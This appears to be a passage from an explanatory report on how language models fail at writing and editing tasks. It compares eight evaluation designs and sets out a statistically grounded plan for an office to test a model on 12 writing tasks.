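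These explanations can all be partly true. Some of the unevenness may also come from how people group tasks. ADeLe's ratings show that two tasks that look alike can require different abilities, so a user who grouped tasks by the abilities they require might find the same model less surprising.

### Have users' expectations improved?

Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they got to know language models, and recommended collecting new judgments over time. Repeating the survey with current users and models would be the most direct way to find out whether people's generalisations have improved. In August 2026 Mineault and colleagues still described people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another as very inaccurate, but they didn't measure those intuitions.

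*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) uses Reddit discussions to study how new releases affect people's views of chatbots. It classifies posts partly by whether they express a mismatch between what the user expected and what the model could do. These posts can show when people feel let down, but they are a poor measure of how well people predict failures. Someone who expects too little and never tries the model has no disappointment to post about, and neither does someone who doesn't notice a wrong answer. Complaints could also fall because models improved while users' judgment stayed the same. To separate these effects, researchers would have to collect people's predictions before showing them a model's answers, then compare the two.

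## What the eight cases share, and how to design such a test

The eight cases differ widely in what they test and what counts as success, and each case's choices limit the conclusions its results can support.

| Case | Source of tasks | Unit tested | Standard of success | Grader | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues | Testers' templates and real messages | One language ability | Expected label, or expected change in output | Program | Whether a system has a particular fault |
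| 25-task survey, by Kocoń and colleagues | Existing labelled datasets | A short text to label or question to answer | Match with the dataset's label | Program | Comparison with specialised systems on those datasets |
| Job tasks, by Mertens and colleagues | O*NET | A written answer of up to 700 words | A manager would accept it unedited | Person with experience of the job | Trends across broad groups of written work |
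| DELEGATE-52, by Laban and colleagues | Real documents with reversible edits | A chain of edits | The original document comes back | Program for each domain | Whether content survives long editing |
| Agents' Last Exam, by Sun and colleagues | Experts' past projects | A whole project | Match with the expert's reference | Mostly programs | Whether one model in one harness can finish such projects |
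| EvalTree, ProbeLLM and similar programs | Benchmarks and model-written probes | A group of related questions | Correct answer | Program or model | Where to look for weak spots |
| ADeLe, by Zhou and colleagues | 20 benchmarks | One instance with rated demands | Correct answer | Comparison with reference answers | Which instances a model will probably fail |
| Human expectations, by Vafa and colleagues | Two benchmarks | A person's guess about a model's next answer | The guess matches the result | Answer key | Where people will probably trust a model too much |

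The same work can pass one of these standards and fail another, so readers can't average scores from different rows, though they can compare the kinds of failure.

### Limits that recur across designs

The next table compares the main limits in language work, including those from the smaller studies related to each case.

| Limit | Where it appeared | Newest model with the problem |
|---|---|---|
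| Loses or leaves out material when there is a lot of it | Counting items, long lists of rules, document editing, expert projects, error diagnosis | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Succeeds or fails depending on details that shouldn't matter | CheckList, altered maths problems, reworded prompts | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gives an answer when it should decline or report a problem | 25-task survey, unanswerable maths problems, expert projects | Claude Opus 4.7 |
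| Corrupts existing content while editing | Document editing | GPT-5.4 |
| Does worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text | Ciphers and word puzzles | o1-preview |
| Uses emotion labels differently from annotators | Labelled datasets | GPT-6 Luna |
| Picks the wrong sense of a word | Labelled datasets | Mostly gone from the leading models of 2026 |

The pattern with the broadest support is that models have trouble with large amounts of material. All-or-nothing scoring explains part of this, because one error fails the whole task and a longer task gives more chances to make one. But it can't explain the editing results, because DELEGATE-52 scores the share of content that survives. A model with a constant error rate per entry would score about the same on long and short documents, yet GPT-5.4 did much worse on long ones, at least in the five domains where Laban and colleagues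 varied the length.

A limit that appears under only one test design may still be common. Of the eight cases, only DELEGATE-52 checks whether a model leaves existing content intact. The job raters saw only new text, so their study couldn't have found damage to existing content.

Agreement between designs is also weaker evidence when the designs share parts. OpenAI's models wrote, selected, rated or diagnosed some of the material in five of the eight cases. If those models miss some kind of error, it may go undetected in all five.

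Identifying word senses is the clearest example of a weakness that faded. Tagging names has improved too, especially when models see labelled examples first. Both tasks have fixed answers and plenty of public training data, which may be why developers could improve performance on them sooner than on long documents. Editing has improved quickly but isn't solved. None of the later cases repeats CheckList's negation tests on a current model, so they don't show whether models still have trouble with negation.

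### Task, wording or kind of model

Two failures that look the same can have different causes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys published failures and sorts them into three types. *Fundamental* failures come from how developers build and train large language models, and appear in many tasks. *Application-specific limitations* occur in a particular area of work where people expect a model to be competent. *Robustness issues* occur when a small change, such as new wording, changes the result.

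The "reversal curse" is a well-supported example of a fundamental failure. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't work out that "B is A". Researchers first found this in GPT-type models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. A later study found that BERT, which learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides, doesn't have the problem. This suggests that the direction of training causes it.

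Song and colleagues report that earlier information disrupts a model's recall of later updates far more than it disrupts a person's. This closely resembles the error in the budget meeting, where the staff moved a report from 3 March to 10 March. Some researchers attribute such memory problems to the model's attention spreading out when a task is complex. If that is the cause, the same model should also miss refunds in expense claims and corrected figures in reports.

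The survey's main example of an application-specific limitation is difficulty judging what other people believe or intend. GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests of this ability. GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of them, but simple changes to the tests still cause errors. In an office, a model answering a complaint might misjudge what the customer already knows. To test robustness, researchers use invariance tests like CheckList's, such as reordering multiple-choice options or renaming the variables in a program.

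The types overlap. Song and colleagues class biases such as giving too much weight to early information as fundamental, but these biases often show up as sensitivity to wording. A tester therefore can't tell the type from a single failure and has to make comparisons:

- **Change the wording.** The office rewrites the request for minutes several ways without changing the facts. If some versions reliably work, it can adopt one of them as a template.
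- **Change the task.** The office gives the model expense claims with later refunds. If the model handles those well, the problem may be specific to minutes, and adding examples of good minutes to the prompt might help.
- **Change the model.** The office gives the same meetings to models from other developers. If they all fail, switching supplier won't help, but asking the model to list every correction before it writes the minutes might. The office should also check its instances and grading, since a faulty answer key would make every model fail too.

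Most of the survey's evidence concerns models up to 2025, so "fundamental" is best read as a hypothesis about the cause, not a claim that the failure is permanent. Song and colleagues also explain that research in this area usually starts with a simple test that exposes a glaring failure, followed by a larger study of how general it is. This literature is a good source of failures to test for, but it can't show how often they happen at work. It also has little on long conversations, which are closer to how people use these models.

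### How smooth averages and jagged results fit together

Mertens and colleagues found steady gains across thousands of job tasks, while in other cases, models did one job perfectly and ruined the next. Both findings can be true, because many sudden changes at different times can add up to a smooth average. Suppose a test has 1,000 instances, and a different 100 switch from always failing to always passing with each of ten model releases. The average rises by 10 points per release, although no single instance improves gradually.

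The MIT data can't show whether real tasks behave like this, because each model answered too few instances of any one task. The study's reported standard deviation for acceptance, 0.49, doesn't help, because any yes-or-no measure with the same mean of 0.60 has that standard deviation (√(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49). It would be 0.49 whether every task succeeded 60% of the time or three-fifths of tasks always succeeded and the rest always failed.

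Steady progress can also look uneven because tasks start at different levels. In the MIT trend, the log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year for every task. If a task's current success rate is p, the success rate itself rises at a yearly pace of

0.411 × p × (1 − p)

That is about 10 percentage points a year for a task at 50%, under 4 points at 90%, and less than 1 point at 2%. The task at 2% would seem to be barely improving even though, on this measure, it was improving as fast as the others.

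The editing results show the same contrast. GPT-5.4's average score fell smoothly, but most of the damage came in sudden drops, which happened at different points in different runs.

Someone forecasting change across the whole economy can use the smooth curve. An office with 12 tasks has too few for the ups and downs to cancel out, so it has to examine each task.

### What 445 benchmarks leave out

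The office can learn from the weaknesses of published tests before designing its own. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, which is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. A test of "writing minutes" that checks only spelling and layout would have low construct validity.

A review of AI benchmarks started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed the final 445. Almost every article had a weakness in at least one area. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. A human baseline was included in 32.4%, and a comparison with a more realistic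 setting in 31.2%.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. **Define what the benchmark measures.** Most articles gave a definition (78.2%), but nearly half of those definitions were contested. If the ability has several parts, developers should measure each one separately.
2. **Measure only that.** About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required a structured output format, which can defeat a model that is otherwise able to do the task.
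3. **Choose representative items.** Problems from an exam that bans calculators have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so they don't show how a model handles larger ones.
4. **Acknowledge the limits of reused data.** Developers who adapt an older dataset should explain its weaknesses and compare results on the two versions.
5. **Prepare for leaks.** Models may have seen the questions in training, so developers should check for this and keep some items private.
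6. **Use statistics to compare models.** Developers should report the sample size, justify it and give the uncertainty of each main score.
7. **Analyse the errors.** Failures may come from something other than the ability in question.
8. **Justify the benchmark's validity.** Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems on which the two ChatGPT surveys disagreed. They consider it generally valid for grade-school maths, but are more cautious about using it to test logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem needs, as ADeLe does. Zhou and colleagues found that some benchmarks meant to test a single ability, including TempReason and TruthQuest, often make high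 demands on other abilities too.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 articles and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and five of the eight cases here came after its cut-off date.

### A test for an office with 12 writing tasks

Suppose an office wants to know which of 12 writing tasks it can give to a model. The tasks include minutes, job adverts, replies to complaints and summaries of reports. The office can test at most 20 instances of each, or 240 in all.

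**The office samples from real work.** It lists every request from the past year, sorts the requests by task and draws 40 at random for each task. It uses 20 of them in the first round and puts the other 20 away unread. Each request keeps its original instructions and attachments, however messy. Staff shouldn't pick the requests themselves, because they will tend to remember the unusual ones.

The list also shows how common each task is, so the office can weight each task's failure rate by its share of the requests.

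Before anyone sees an output, the people responsible for each task agree on what would make an output unusable. Minutes, for example, could be unusable if they omit a decision or get any name, date or amount wrong. People who set the standard after reading some fluent outputs may adjust it to fit them. Each instance gets a pass or a fail, plus a note on what went wrong and whether a quick reading would reveal it. Mineault and colleagues argue that developers should make AI failures detectable as well as rarer, and the office could use these notes to see which errors its reviewers are likely to miss.

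**The grading is blind.** Someone who isn't grading gives all the documents the same layout and shuffles them. The office also mixes in five documents per task that its own staff wrote for other requests. If graders reject 10% of the human documents, the office shouldn't expect them to accept 100% of a model's. A second person independently grades 60 of the documents to show how consistent the standard is.

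**Repeat some runs.** The office runs five instances of each task two more times. These repeats show how erratic the model is, but they are no substitute for more instances. If every one of n instances gets m runs, the results are worth about as much as

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate instances, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same instance. Three runs of 20 instances are worth 60 instances if the runs are unrelated (ρ = 0), 30 if ρ is 0.5, and only 20 if every instance always gives the same result (ρ = 1).

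At ten minutes per document, grading takes about 80 hours: 50 for the 240 outputs and 60 human documents, 10 for the second grader, and 20 for the 120 repeats.

If the AI appears weak on a task in the first round, the office checks that result with a second test on the 20 instances it set aside.

### What 20 instances can show

Suppose the model passes all 20 job adverts. If its true failure rate is p and the instances are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 20 passes only 5% of the time:

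(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A perfect score on 20 instances is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. To lower that limit to 5%, the office would need 59 instances without a failure, and for 1% it would need 299.

If all 240 instances pass, the same calculation puts the average failure rate across the 12 tasks below about 1.2%. A single task could still have a much higher rate, since the average is also about 1.2% if one task fails 14% of the time and the other 11 never fail. If the office wants 95% confidence in the limits for all 12 tasks together, it can divide the 5% chance of error among them, which raises the limit for each task to about 24%.

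A small sample can also make a good task look bad. Suppose every task truly fails 5% of the time, and the office flags any task with three or more failures in 20. The chance of exactly k failures is

C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k instances fail. This gives 35.8% for no failures, 37.7% for one and 18.9% for two, or 92.45% in total. Each task therefore has a 7.55% chance of three or more. The chance that none of the 12 tasks reaches three is 0.9245¹² ≈ 0.39, so the chance that at least one does is about 61%. More often than not, the office would find a "weak spot" in a model that is equally good at everything.

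Careless grading can have the same effect. If the model's work is perfect but the grader wrongly rejects one document in 20, the calculation is identical.

The second batch removes most of these false alarms. The next table assumes that the office counts a task as a weak spot only if the AI fails it three or more times in each batch.

| True failure rate | Chance of a flag in the first batch | Chance of confirmation in both |
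|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 15% | 60% | 35% |
| 30% | 96% | 93% |

If the AI fails 5% of the time on each of 12 tasks, the chance of confirming at least one false weak spot falls from 61% to under 7%. The method is good at finding severe weaknesses, but it would miss a task with a 15% failure rate about two times in three, so a task without a flag could still have a moderate weakness. If a 15% failure rate would be unacceptable for some task, the office should start with a larger sample of it.

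The office should also estimate a flagged task's failure rate from the second batch alone. A task with a true rate of 5% that is flagged by chance will average 3.25 failures in its first batch, or about 16%, and one failure in its second, or 5%. Combining the two batches gives an estimate of about 11%, more than double the true rate, because the office retests only the tasks that did badly in the first batch.

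### From the test to everyday use

The test directly shows how the model did on 240 past requests. The office will want to extend that result in four ways, and each needs different evidence.

The smallest step is from the tested instances to new instances of the same tasks. Random sampling supports this step as long as the work stays similar. If the office buys new transcription software, its old transcripts may no longer be a good guide to the new ones. A random sample may also contain few borderline cases, the kind that the small networks Tsiokos trained tended to misread. The office can also write some deliberately awkward instances, but it should leave them out of the failure rate.

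Extending the result to similar tasks is riskier. Laban and colleagues warn users not to assume that a model that works well in one domain will work well in another, and Vafa and colleagues found that people's guesses about this can be badly wrong. Before using the model for a thirteenth task, such as summarising interviews, the office could check how well it can predict the results for the 12 tasks it has tested. For each task, someone who hasn't seen its results would predict its failure rate from the other 11. If the predictions are often far off, the office has no good basis for guessing how the model will do on interviews and should test it on 20 of them.

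When a new model version comes out, or the harness or standard prompt changes, the office should rerun the same 240 instances and look at which results changed. Suppose the old version failed 30 and the new one fails 22. The new version might have fixed 20 failures and introduced 12 others. Even if neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. The 12 new failures matter more to the staff who rely on those tasks, though some may be due to chance and need repeat runs. Song and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent collection of difficult cases and adding new ones as researchers find them. But the office should retest old passes too, because a set of only old failures can't show what has got worse.

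Testing task by task may become less worthwhile as AI systems improve. In Gans's model, while a system is too unreliable to use blindly, knowing where it is reliable and improving it each make the other more valuable. Once the system is good enough to use blindly, each makes the other less valuable.

Real use is the hardest step, because it depends on what people do with the model. A real office has to gather the facts that Mertens and colleagues supplied in their prompts. Users' requests may also differ from the test tasks. Kocoń and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that only 18% of its API users gave GPT-3 tasks like those in standard language datasets. Sampling test tasks from past requests helps, but staff may give the model different work once they have it.

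The office also needs to know how many errors get past the staff who check the work. If the model gets 10% of documents wrong and staff catch 70% of those errors, about 3% of the documents that go out will be wrong. A new version might get only 5% wrong but make errors that are harder to spot. If staff caught just 30% of them, 3.5% of documents would go out wrong, which is more than with the less accurate version.

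Only a trial in normal work can measure this. The office could use the model for three months, record which requests staff give it, and then pick 100 of the finished documents at random. Someone who wasn't involved would check each one against its sources. If all 100 are correct, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such documents go out with an error.
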